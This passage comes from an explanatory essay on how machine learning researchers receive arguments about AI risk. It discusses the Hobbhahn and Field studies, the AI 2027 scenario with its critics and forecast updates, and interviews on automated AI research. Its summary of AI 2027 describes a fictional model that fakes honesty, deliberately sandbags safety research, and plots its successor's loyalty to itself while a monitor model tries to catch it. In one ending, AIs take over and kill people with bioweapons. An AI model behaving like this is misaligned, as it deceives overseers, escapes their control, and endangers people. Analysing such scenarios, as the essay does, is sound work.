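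This advice concerns the order of the conversation as much as its content. When a commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn's own poster warned of "catastrophic outcomes", he replied that many conversations did reach existential risk, but only after about half an hour of other discussion. He also distinguished between saying that a catastrophe is plausible but uncertain and saying "We're all gonna die". His experience is some of the best evidence that framing matters, because he discussed much the same danger in both kinds of conversation. But he kept no systematic record, and people who listen for half an hour are probably more receptive than those who walk away after a minute.

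Another commenter worried that leaving out existential risk would also cause misunderstandings. When Hobbhahn mentioned AI safety, many academics thought he meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical software. Someone who heard only about the reliability of neural networks might conclude that their own work already covered the problem, and Hobbhahn found that people often preferred to describe their existing research as safety research rather than change it.

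Hobbhahn found that detailed explanations of how deep learning could go wrong, such as Cotra's and Ngo's, usually worked well. This seems to contradict the ratings that Gates and Burns collected, but Hobbhahn made these arguments in conversation, where he could answer questions and drop whatever wasn't working. Gates and Burns's participants read Cotra's essay alone, between two other long assignments. Hobbhahn was also a machine learning researcher talking to his peers, which the participants had said they wanted.

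He also stopped trying to convince people that they should work on AI safety, and instead only explained why some researchers do. He compared his earlier approach to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, likened academics' distrust of the AI safety community to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics who feel that suspicion have a reason to be wary of the community's technical arguments too.

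Hobbhahn found students generally more open than professors, but he had talked to only a handful of professors. He suggested that professors were more committed to their current research and had seen earlier excitement about AI collapse. Gates found no clear relation between age and sympathy for the arguments, and slightly more sympathy at highly ranked universities. Neither result is strong, because Gates compared dozens of characteristics and some would appear to matter by chance.

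The conversations also became easier over about three years. Hobbhahn may have become better at explaining, or people may have trusted him more once he was a doctoral student himself. He also thought that AI had become good enough for people to picture the danger, and that a few respected academics were now working on it. Anyone who changed how they presented the argument during those years would therefore have had easier conversations, whether or not the new version was better.

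### A randomised test

A survey published in January 2025 is the only one of these studies to assign arguments at random. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics and a tenth AI safety researchers. About one in ten of those who received an invitation responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, spent a few minutes reading one of four short texts, then rated the same statements again:

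- Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which Gates and Burns had also used.
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about new technologies by Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems.
- *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes very powerful AI arriving within a few years.
- A news article from WIRED about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentions neither human-level AI nor existential risk and served as the control.

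None of the texts changed the answers by a statistically significant amount. Agreement that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" fell slightly, and agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks rose slightly, but chance could explain both. Participants found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. It had ranked fifth of eight in the earlier study, against a different set of texts, so a text's rank is weak evidence of how persuasive it is in general.

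The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 for each text. If individual answers typically shifted up or down by about three quarters of a point for unrelated reasons, the study had a good chance of detecting a text's effect only if the text moved readers roughly 0.6 points more than the control did. That would be a large shift for a few minutes' reading. People who answer the same questions twice in one sitting may also want to appear consistent.

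Half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect, while Field's participants hardly changed their answers. An hour of personal conversation could well be more persuasive than a short text, but the two studies also measured different things. Gates asked people whether they had been affected, while Field compared their answers to nine specific questions. Field's test is stricter, but it would miss someone who had started to take the subject seriously without yet changing any answers.

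### Unfamiliar or unconvinced?

Field suspected that many sceptics didn't know the arguments. For example, 63 percent of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the general idea behind the shutdown argument in Gates's interviews. People who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, and less likely to believe that "we can always just turn off our AIs".

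But the correlations are weak, and their cause is unclear. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and the sample included some who did so for a living. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, reading the arguments should reduce it, but the assigned texts had no clear effect. The extracts may have been too short to make up for years of not reading about the subject.

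Participants' answers suggest that many had mixed views about catastrophic risks from AI. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks, and 43 percent thought the risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, and the AAAI panel of 2009 had combined similar views. A poll that asked only the first question would make researchers look much more alarmed than one that asked only the second.

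### Fast takeoff and nanotechnology

These studies contain very little about the classic scenario. Gates and Burns tested nothing by Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so the low ratings for Carlsmith and Cotra can't show what researchers would have thought of diamondoid bacteria or a machine that improves itself in days. They also left out Christiano's gradual scenario. Gates's main interview questions did not mention takeoff speed or nanotechnology, and the AI chief executive could have arrived after decades of slow progress. In 2025 interviewers asked 25 researchers about automated AI research and an intelligence explosion, but did not compare different ways of presenting the scenario.

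The objections Gates heard apply to fast and gradual scenarios alike. A researcher who thinks AI will never do every human job has no reason to care how quickly it would improve afterwards. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that AI able to outperform the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. However, someone who expects developers to catch problems in testing might be less confident about a very fast takeoff, because developers would have less time. Gates tagged six interviewees as mentioning paperclips, presumably a reference to Bostrom's thought experiment, but the tag alone doesn't show whether they were mocking it.

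Of the texts used in the studies, Aschenbrenner's comes closest to describing a fast takeoff. In the full essay, he extends past growth in computing power and efficiency to predict AI that can replace AI researchers by about 2027, with an intelligence explosion soon after. One of Field's participants objected that the argument from "OOM-level improvements in X-years" (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten) reminded them of the reasoning in Kurzweil's books. Another wrote that anyone who could predict the future by extending a trend would be rich from the stock market. LeCun had made a similar objection to Kurzweil in 2015.

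Hobbhahn's simplest pitch also relied on extending a trend. He asked people to consider how good GPT-3 was, how fast language models were improving and what could go wrong with a similar system ten years later. This usually made them think that somebody should work on the problem. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he let them imagine the outcome and didn't need them to accept a date. He warned that most people will think you're crazy if you say that powerful AI is coming soon. That objection is to an early arrival rather than a fast takeoff, though stories about AI often combine the two.

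Reactions to nanotechnology are even harder to find. Joy's essay of 2000 warned about self-copying nanomachines as well as robots and genetic engineering, but Field used only an excerpt and did not ask about nanotechnology separately. Hobbhahn reports that some people found AI safety "sci-fi" at first, without saying which part of it they meant. In Gates's interviews, 83 participants agreed to share anonymous transcripts, so someone could easily count how many raised self-improvement, takeoff speed or nanotechnology without prompting, and record what they said. This would show how often researchers associate these ideas with AI risk, but not whether the association puts them off.

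### Separating framing from content

To find out whether framing matters, an experimenter would have to change the framing and leave the claim alone. Suppose every participant reads a two-page text claiming that AI systems might take over AI research, improve rapidly and escape human control. The experimenter prepares different versions and gives each participant one of them at random:

| Feature | One version | The other version |
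|---|---|---|
| Example of how the AI gains power | Molecular nanotechnology | Cyberattacks |
| Name for the process | "Intelligence explosion" | "Automated AI research" |
| Person recommending the text | A machine learning professor | A writer on AI risk |
| Time from human-level to far superhuman AI | Two weeks | Ten years |

The name and the recommendation are framing, but the time is part of the claim. The example is partly framing and partly claim, because nanotechnology adds assumptions about chemistry. Each version should therefore explain that the argument doesn't depend on the example, and participants should afterwards write down what they think the text claimed. If readers of the nanotechnology version remember a more extreme claim, the example has changed how they understood the same argument.

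A reader of Gates and Burns's post suggested testing the effect of status by swapping the authors' names, but that would mean lying to participants. The experimenter could instead ask a professor and a writer to honestly recommend the same text, then show each participant only one of the recommendations.

Participants would say how much they liked the text and estimate the probability that AI will escape human control. Their estimates could depend on how the question is worded. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, notes that researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave much later dates for the full automation of labour than for high-level machine intelligence, a very similar idea. Asking about the probability in two or three different ways would guard against this. To measure action, the experimenter could offer everyone a place at a technical workshop and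 ask six months later whether they had changed anything in their work.

The experiment would need many more people than the earlier studies had. If ratings vary about as much as they did for Gates and Burns, detecting a half-point difference in liking caused by any one feature would take around 150 participants, and detecting a difference of a fifth of a point would take about 900. Testing whether nanotechnology hurts ratings more when the recommendation comes from a writer than from a professor would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had enough respondents for all but the last of these, so a well-funded survey could recruit enough for the others.

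Even a large experiment would show only how researchers react now. In 2008 hardly anyone had used a program that could write an essay, let alone one that could help design its successor. A researcher who reads calmly about an intelligence explosion today may have found the idea absurd in 2008, and the experiment could not reproduce that earlier reaction, however the arguments were worded.

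## AI 2027 and its critics

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of how AI might go from clumsy assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. None of the texts that machine learning researchers had rated in studies by early 2025 told the story of a fast takeoff from beginning to end. *AI 2027* also gave critics who had complained that such stories were vague dates, numbers and computer code to examine.

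### From coding agents to superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who had argued about nanofactories with titotal, led the AI 2027 project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He had written a similar forecast in 2021 that predicted models that reason step by step in text, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the new predictions into a readable story, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date on the 2021 forecast might mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. For AI 2027, the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people.

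The story follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company that trains its models above all to help with AI research. In mid-2025 its agents can order a burrito, but they often bungle the job. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 has made algorithmic progress, the discovery of better training methods, half as fast again. OpenBrain now learns in a week what would otherwise take a week and a half. Each new model increases the speed-up:

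| Date in the story | System | Ability | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems quickly | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" | Does any coding task the best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply | 4 times |
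| August to September 2027 | Agent-4, a "superhuman AI researcher" | Better than any human at every part of AI research | 25, then 50 times |

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI is vastly better at research than the best human by November 2027, and much better than the best human at every intellectual task by December.

These speed-ups are small relative to the number of AI workers. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, yet research goes only four times as fast, because coding is just one part of the work and experiments need chips. Better algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the rest. When algorithms improve ten times as fast in June and computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress is about five times as fast.

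Agent-3 depends on two advances that researchers had already tried on a smaller scale. Language models in 2025 reasoned by writing out their thoughts as text, and each word or piece of a word carries only about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back to itself. People can't read these lists, but they can carry over a thousand times as much information. AI 2027 cites a 2024 Meta experiment with this method. OpenBrain also lets a model use a lot of computing power on a difficult problem, trains a new model to reach the same answer quickly, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play Go in much the same way.

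Agent-4 becomes dangerous because of how OpenBrain trains it. The company rewards success at difficult tasks, but can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. Agent-4 learns to appear honest, and cares much more about getting research done than about the company's written rules. When OpenBrain has it design its successor, Agent-5, it tries to make the new model loyal to itself. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, catches it after finding that it does some safety research better when random noise disrupts its thinking, which suggests that it had been doing the work badly on purpose.

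### Two endings

In the scenario, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times in October 2027, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and China, which stole Agent-2 in February, is only two months behind.

In the first ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials by being the best adviser they have ever had. It and its Chinese counterpart each persuade their own government to build robot factories and new weapons. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty that replaces both of them with a joint successor, which secretly serves their goals and has no rival. A year later, because people are in the way of its factories, the successor releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, triggers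 them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

In the AI Futures Project's other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the link between copies of Agent-4, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The government gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of rival American companies, and safer successors eventually reach a real agreement with the Chinese AI. This version ends with cures for many diseases, basic incomes and rockets leaving for other planets, but a tiny group of people controls the AIs.

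### What it keeps from the classic scenario

AI 2027 keeps all four parts of the classic scenario in some form. AI systems build better AI systems, and the takeoff is fast, with only nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. One system ends up controlling everything, although through a deal between two AIs. The decisive technology is an economy of robots that build more robots.

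Nanotechnology plays no part in the takeover. The team comes closest to it in a note on how quickly robot factories might multiply, where they imagine a new kind of algae that covers the oceans in two months and supplies floating factories with material. Agent-5 is very good at ordinary lobbying, but the team deliberately did not make it able to talk anyone into anything, because they expected readers to find that hard to believe and were not sure it was possible.

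AI 2027 differs more from the classic scenario in the years before the takeover. Garfinkel had complained that Bostrom's story jumped from narrow tools to a "brain in a box". In AI 2027, several companies sell useful, flawed and increasingly general systems, and people lose jobs, hold protests and demand hearings. But OpenBrain keeps its best models secret, so the public always sees less than the company's staff.

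The year in the title caused confusion. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach human level, but their median, the date they thought it equally likely to happen before or after, was somewhat later. Team member Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. One of the team later described the scenario, in the comments on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, as roughly an 80th-percentile prediction, meaning this person had given about a one in five chance of things moving at least that fast.

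A story built from the most likely event at each step will usually be too fast, because it leaves out delays that are individually unlikely. Suppose a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 percent chance of delaying AI. None of them belongs in the most likely story, but if they are independent, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one will delay it. The team used these figures to explain why its median forecasts were later than the dates in its story.

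### Machine learning researchers

Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, "highly" recommended the scenario on its website as a way to notice important questions, and added that "nobody has a crystal ball". He did not say that he expected the story to come true, just as he did not when he commented on Yudkowsky and Soares's book five months later.

Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, said he was all for forecasts but that AI 2027 did not seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence" or in how AI was developing. His comments appeared in a New York Times column, reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), which does not report which steps he doubted.

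Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, expected progress to take much longer than in AI 2027. In October 2025 he appeared on the podcast where Kokotajlo and Alexander had launched their scenario, and said the bottleneck for AI agents was "actually making it work". The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) pointed out that coding agents are the first step in AI 2027, so if Karpathy was right, the later steps would be delayed too.

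The most detailed attack came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he called AI 2027 an effective thriller that the team had dressed up as science. He also quoted Ernest Davis, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* critically in 2014. Davis objected to the claim that AI would have "PhD-level knowledge of every field" by the end of 2025. He said he often got the impression that people who make such predictions do not know what expertise is in any field except, possibly, computer science.

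Marcus tried to calculate the probability of the dark ending by assuming that it needs eight independent steps, each with a 5 percent chance, which gives about 4 in 100 billion. He called 5 percent generous but did not derive it from anything. The steps are also not independent, since a superhuman coder would make a superhuman researcher much more likely. If each step had an 80 percent chance, the result would be 17 percent, and even that covers only one way of losing control.

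Marcus had a better argument about training data. Companies can generate endless mathematics and coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but it can't check a forecast of a drone war between India and Pakistan, or of what a 30 percent tariff would do to the world economy. In the story, models become good enough at judging such work in early 2027 to train themselves on it, which Marcus saw little reason to expect. He also complained that new agents appear as if by magic. That criticism is fair for Agent-4, whose "substantial algorithmic strides" the team never describes, but less fair for Agent-3, since the team explains how it works.

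Marcus expected agents like Agent-1 to remain buggy demos for years. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent had annualized revenue of more than $500 million. But he was right to doubt that agents would be great at AI research by the end of that year. They helped a good deal with coding by then, but much less with everything else.

Some AI safety researchers also doubted AI 2027. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, bet that it would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. According to a round-up of reactions by the AI Futures Project, he will pay $800 if he loses and collect $100 if he wins, odds that make sense only for someone at least 89 percent sure of winning.

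These reactions show that a concrete story did not persuade every expert, but they come from a few prominent people. The team chose Bengio's recommendation for its own website, a journalist asked Farhadi for his opinion, and nobody surveyed the researchers who said nothing in public.

### Other readers

Some critics objected mainly to who had written the scenario. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went through the team's credentials on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. They remarked that everyone on the team seemed to have connections with LessWrong, and that the "TIME100" list that included Kokotajlo was the magazine's AI list, not the main one.

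Forecasters and analysts focused more on particular assumptions. Azeem Azhar, who writes about technology, calculated that American tariffs could add 15 to 17 percent to the cost of an advanced data centre. The team replied that the computing power used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 16 percent setback means a delay of less than six weeks. Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, who both play poker, discussed whether an AI could manipulate people. Silver thought that good players learn to resist manipulation, while Konnikova said that resisting it is easier at a poker table, where everyone expects it. The team said its forecast did not depend on the answer.

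Max Harms of MIRI mostly liked AI 2027 but thought its team, the AI Futures Project, had been too quick to put one American company so far ahead. Early in 2026 the team published another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, in which two strong competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain.

Journalists took the scenario seriously without necessarily believing it. Kevin Roose, who wrote the column reprinted by The Star, thought the exercise was worth doing and agreed that powerful AI was coming soon. But he was not convinced that a superhuman coder would automatically acquire the other skills it needed, and he distrusted forecasts that included no major bottlenecks.

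### The bottleneck objection

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman wrote the best-known technical criticism, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He called the scenario the best-researched argument for short timelines, although his own timelines were much longer. The AI 2027 team had estimated that human researchers would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence without AI help. It expected this to take about a year with AI doing the research, which requires a speed-up that eventually reaches about 250 times. Newman argued that every part of the research would have to speed up by roughly that much, and that a single bottleneck would prevent the overall speed-up.

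If a share b of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes 250 times as fast, research as a whole goes 1/(b + (1 − b)/250) times as fast:

| Share of work not sped up | Overall speed-up | Time for a century of research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 times | 5 months |
| 0.4% | 125 times | 10 months |
| 1% | 72 times | 1.4 years |
| 5% | 19 times | 5.4 years |

Newman thought common sense made it likely that at least one task would cause the trouble, perhaps because models do better on benchmarks than in real work. His argument did not depend on knowing which task it would be.

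Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied with a thought experiment about pure mathematics, which needs almost no equipment. If someone made a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians and ran them all at a thousand times normal speed, he would expect mathematics to progress more than a thousand times as fast. The work involves many different tasks, but the copies could do all of them. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best humans at every research task, so it would not have to wait for humans to do any of them.

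Greenblatt made an exception for computing power, but thought that better researchers might get far more out of each experiment. He estimated that the median employee of an AI company uses computing power about a tenth as effectively as the best one. An AI two such gaps ahead of the best employee would be 100 times as effective as that employee. The difference between employees suggests that good judgement greatly reduces the computing power needed, but it is weak evidence that the pattern continues so far beyond the best human. Greenblatt called the extrapolation naive.

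In *Updates from Comments on “AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law”*, Newman conceded that he had misunderstood what the team meant by a superhuman AI researcher. He still found the speed-ups hard to accept, but said his intuition might be wrong. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, one of the scenario's authors agreed that forecasts of this kind resemble project plans, which are usually too optimistic.

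Greenblatt's reply answers Newman's original objection, but part of the problem reappears at an earlier stage. An AI that does 95 percent of research brilliantly and the rest badly is not yet a superhuman AI researcher, so its remaining weaknesses delay that milestone instead of limiting progress after it. The scenario allows five months for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. In those months OpenBrain has to teach its models research judgement, which the team describes as hard to train because feedback is slow and data are scarce.

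### The timeline model

Titotal, the physicist who had investigated diamondoid bacteria, examined the computer model used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One version of the model relies on METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025, the best AIs had a time horizon of about 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate. The forecasters gave similar weight to two possibilities: the horizon would keep doubling about every 4.5 months, or each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the last.

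On the second assumption, the doublings take 4.5 months, then about 4.1, then 3.6, and so on. An infinite series of them adds up to only 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years wherever it starts. Suppose that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, as Lifland assumed. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the two assumptions give:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
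|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

In the last column, making the starting AI 60 billion times less capable delays the superhuman coder by less than eight months. Another critic, Peter Johnson, tried the nanosecond starting point and joked that the model would predict human-level AI within a few years if it started from "a sloth with an abacus".

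The AI Futures Project admitted that it had put the accelerating trend into the model in a "quick-and-dirty way". But it said the trend was meant to describe AI from 2025 onwards, when the data seemed to show acceleration, and should not be applied to a sloth. It also expected acceleration on theoretical grounds, since someone who can manage a month-long project may need few new skills to manage a year-long one. The team had relied more on a separate model that estimated the gaps between benchmarks and real work.

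Titotal doubted that the argument about projects applied to language models, which learn from examples and have fewer examples of long tasks. He also objected that the 10 percent figure was fixed, although it strongly affected the result. Lifland let it vary in a later version and agreed to drop one supporting argument that, if anything, pointed the other way. In July 2025 the team made changes that pushed the median back by a year and a half. It later found that it had drawn a curve on the website incorrectly.

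This criticism shows that the early dates in one of the two models came largely from an assumption with little evidence behind it. It does not show that a superhuman coder will arrive late. Readers who saw only the graphs would have had trouble noticing how much the dates depended on that assumption, and Titotal had to read the team's published code to find out.

### How the forecast has fared

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on measurable quantities had advanced at 58 to 66 percent of the scenario's pace.

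| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The total depends heavily on the averaging method. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, so the team preferred to average by category. The time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the team's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve shown on the website. The score for how much AI speeds up research was especially low, mainly because the team now thought AI had sped up research less in early 2025 than it had originally assumed. Most of the year's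 progress therefore only brought the speedup to the level the scenario had assumed at its start.

At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the team expected growth in computing power to slow, it moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project then shortened its forecasts again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He moved the date because time horizons had been doubling about every four months and the latest coding agents had impressed him.

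In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, and offered 75 percent as a convenient single figure. The prediction that companies would be automating coding by early 2026 had held up well, and Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, compared with six in the scenario. But China had not merged its AI companies into one national project, and American companies were less secure than the fictional OpenBrain. The team's worst error was expecting many more Americans to name AI as the country's most important problem than did.

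The August update also introduced a simpler way to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers about twice as fast, a gain of 100%, and that this gain doubled every five months. He thought an automated coder would make them about 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Reaching that would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Forecasts based on revenue and on time horizons produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the forecasters had chosen many inputs by judgement, and they admitted that they might have leaned towards the answers they already believed.

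In AI 2027, AI nearly doubles the speed of algorithmic research by the end of 2026. In October, METR reported a doubled pace of progress at Anthropic. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the scenario's timing was close on this point.

Outside views moved slightly in the same direction. FutureSearch, which had helped to make the original timeline forecast and was its most cautious contributor, had found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) listed an unnerving number of parallels between the scenario and real events. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become very good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, as Agent-1 does in the scenario, and Anthropic had given access to only about 40 organisations. The US government had also punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its models, and FutureSearch compared this with the scenario's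 OpenBrain dismissing employees who sympathise with AI safety.

The hacking parallel is close, but the one about dismissals is loose. A long story contains so many events that a sympathetic reader will always find some matches. The writer at FutureSearch acknowledged that it is hard to grade a story for accuracy, and moved the company's median forecast for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. Even after that increase, the scenario's date for a superhuman AI researcher would be unusually early.

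### Attention and persuasion

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Introducing a later scenario by the same team, Rodriguez and Cox wrote that millions of people had read AI 2027, including Vice President JD Vance. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

This attention is very little evidence that people believed the scenario. Bender and Hanna devoted a whole discussion to mocking it. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat was much more receptive. He told Kokotajlo that after reading the scenario he had spent about two hours thinking dark thoughts about the future, then put them aside because he had a job and children to attend to.

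The concrete detail in AI 2027 improved the criticism it received. Unlike the AAAI panel of 2009, its critics could say which step they doubted, run the code, calculate the cost of a tariff or place a bet, and the team corrected several mistakes as a result. But most of these critics were forecasters, bloggers and safety researchers who already followed the subject. Among better-known machine learning researchers, Farhadi still saw too little evidence, and Davis thought the detail showed ignorance. Bengio recommended the scenario, but he had already been worried about AI for two years. Nothing in the public record suggests that the detail changed the minds of researchers who had rejected fast takeoff.

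The scenario's specificity also gave critics something easy to hold against the team. By November 2025, most of the forecasters expected later dates, and the team had to add a note to the website explaining what the year in the title meant. The specificity that made the note necessary also let people check the scenario's accuracy.

Forecasters who shortened their timelines in 2026 mostly cited the performance of new models, but the scenario may still have affected how they interpreted that performance. The writer at FutureSearch compared the news about Mythos with passages written a year earlier and found later parts of the story more believable. That effect depends on events continuing to resemble the story, and the same writer noticed that China, which plays a major part in AI 2027, had done very little.

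## How automated AI research became an ordinary subject at the labs

In the summer of 2025, a few months after AI 2027 appeared, staff at frontier labs were discussing automated AI research at work, while many academics still avoided the subject. By the end of 2026 the subject had its own workshop at a leading machine learning conference, Anthropic had published internal figures on it, and more than a thousand lab employees had asked the US government to help prepare for it.

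### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, nine were academics, and five came from other technology companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion, what might prevent one, and how much automated AI research worried them.

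Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. In six, they raised the concentration of power, since the first company or country to automate AI research might extend its lead over everyone else.

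Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. However, participants in 16 of the interviews doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, most often a shortage of computing power. At least 11 people must therefore have both doubted an explosion and considered automated research a severe risk. One lab researcher complained of an "all or nothing view" in which self-improvement does not exist today and then one day somebody gets it working, and thought the process was much more gradual.

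Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Some thought the hard part was judging ideas, because a model can easily produce thousands of them. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. Another participant thought that once models could reliably rank their own answers, researchers' time would no longer hold back progress.

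### Labs and universities

All the participants from frontier labs said they and their colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised worries about it themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics often said they had given the subject little thought. A doctoral student said anyone who brought it up in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discussed the same ideas freely.

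The two groups also disagreed about the technical path to automated research. Most lab researchers thought steady improvements to existing methods would lead there, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. There were exceptions, including one professor who described automated research as an enormous search through the choices that go into building a model and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

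Field and colleagues attribute the split mainly to culture and experience. AI has a long history of unfulfilled promises, and peer review rewards people who find faults. The professor who saw no obstacle also said that academics who don't criticise seem not to know enough. People at the labs, by contrast, remembered a series of confident predictions about what AI could not do that turned out to be wrong. Participants also said that firm believers tend to leave universities for the labs. Sceptics among them added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors.

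Attitudes may depend on country as well as employer. A professor in China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away and that Chinese companies were more interested in selling applications. Participants with European experience described similar scepticism. The study acknowledges that there were too few of these participants for a real comparison.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

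These 25 people are not representative of the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven took part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, one of which was about self-improving models. The other ten came from recommendations and from contacts made through MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. People who have written about a subject rarely consider it absurd, so it is not surprising that only two dismissed it. By contrast, half the respondents to the much larger AI Impacts survey of 2016 thought a similar argument was unlikely to be correct.

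Field devised the categories alone after reading the transcripts, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. For the charts that divide participants by opinion, the team had Anthropic's model Claude classify each speaker's position from the transcript. Some of the totals also don't match. The study reports in one place that two people dismissed recursive self-improvement and in another that all but one accepted it as possible, which is a small difference, but one person is 4 percent of a group of 25.

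The evidence about academia is especially thin. Five of the nine academics were doctoral students, including the one who used the word "crackpot". The claim that academics can't discuss the subject for fear of losing funding came from a researcher at a lab. The interviews are much better evidence that people at several competing labs could talk about recursive improvement without embarrassment, because those participants were describing their own workplaces.

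### A workshop in Rio de Janeiro

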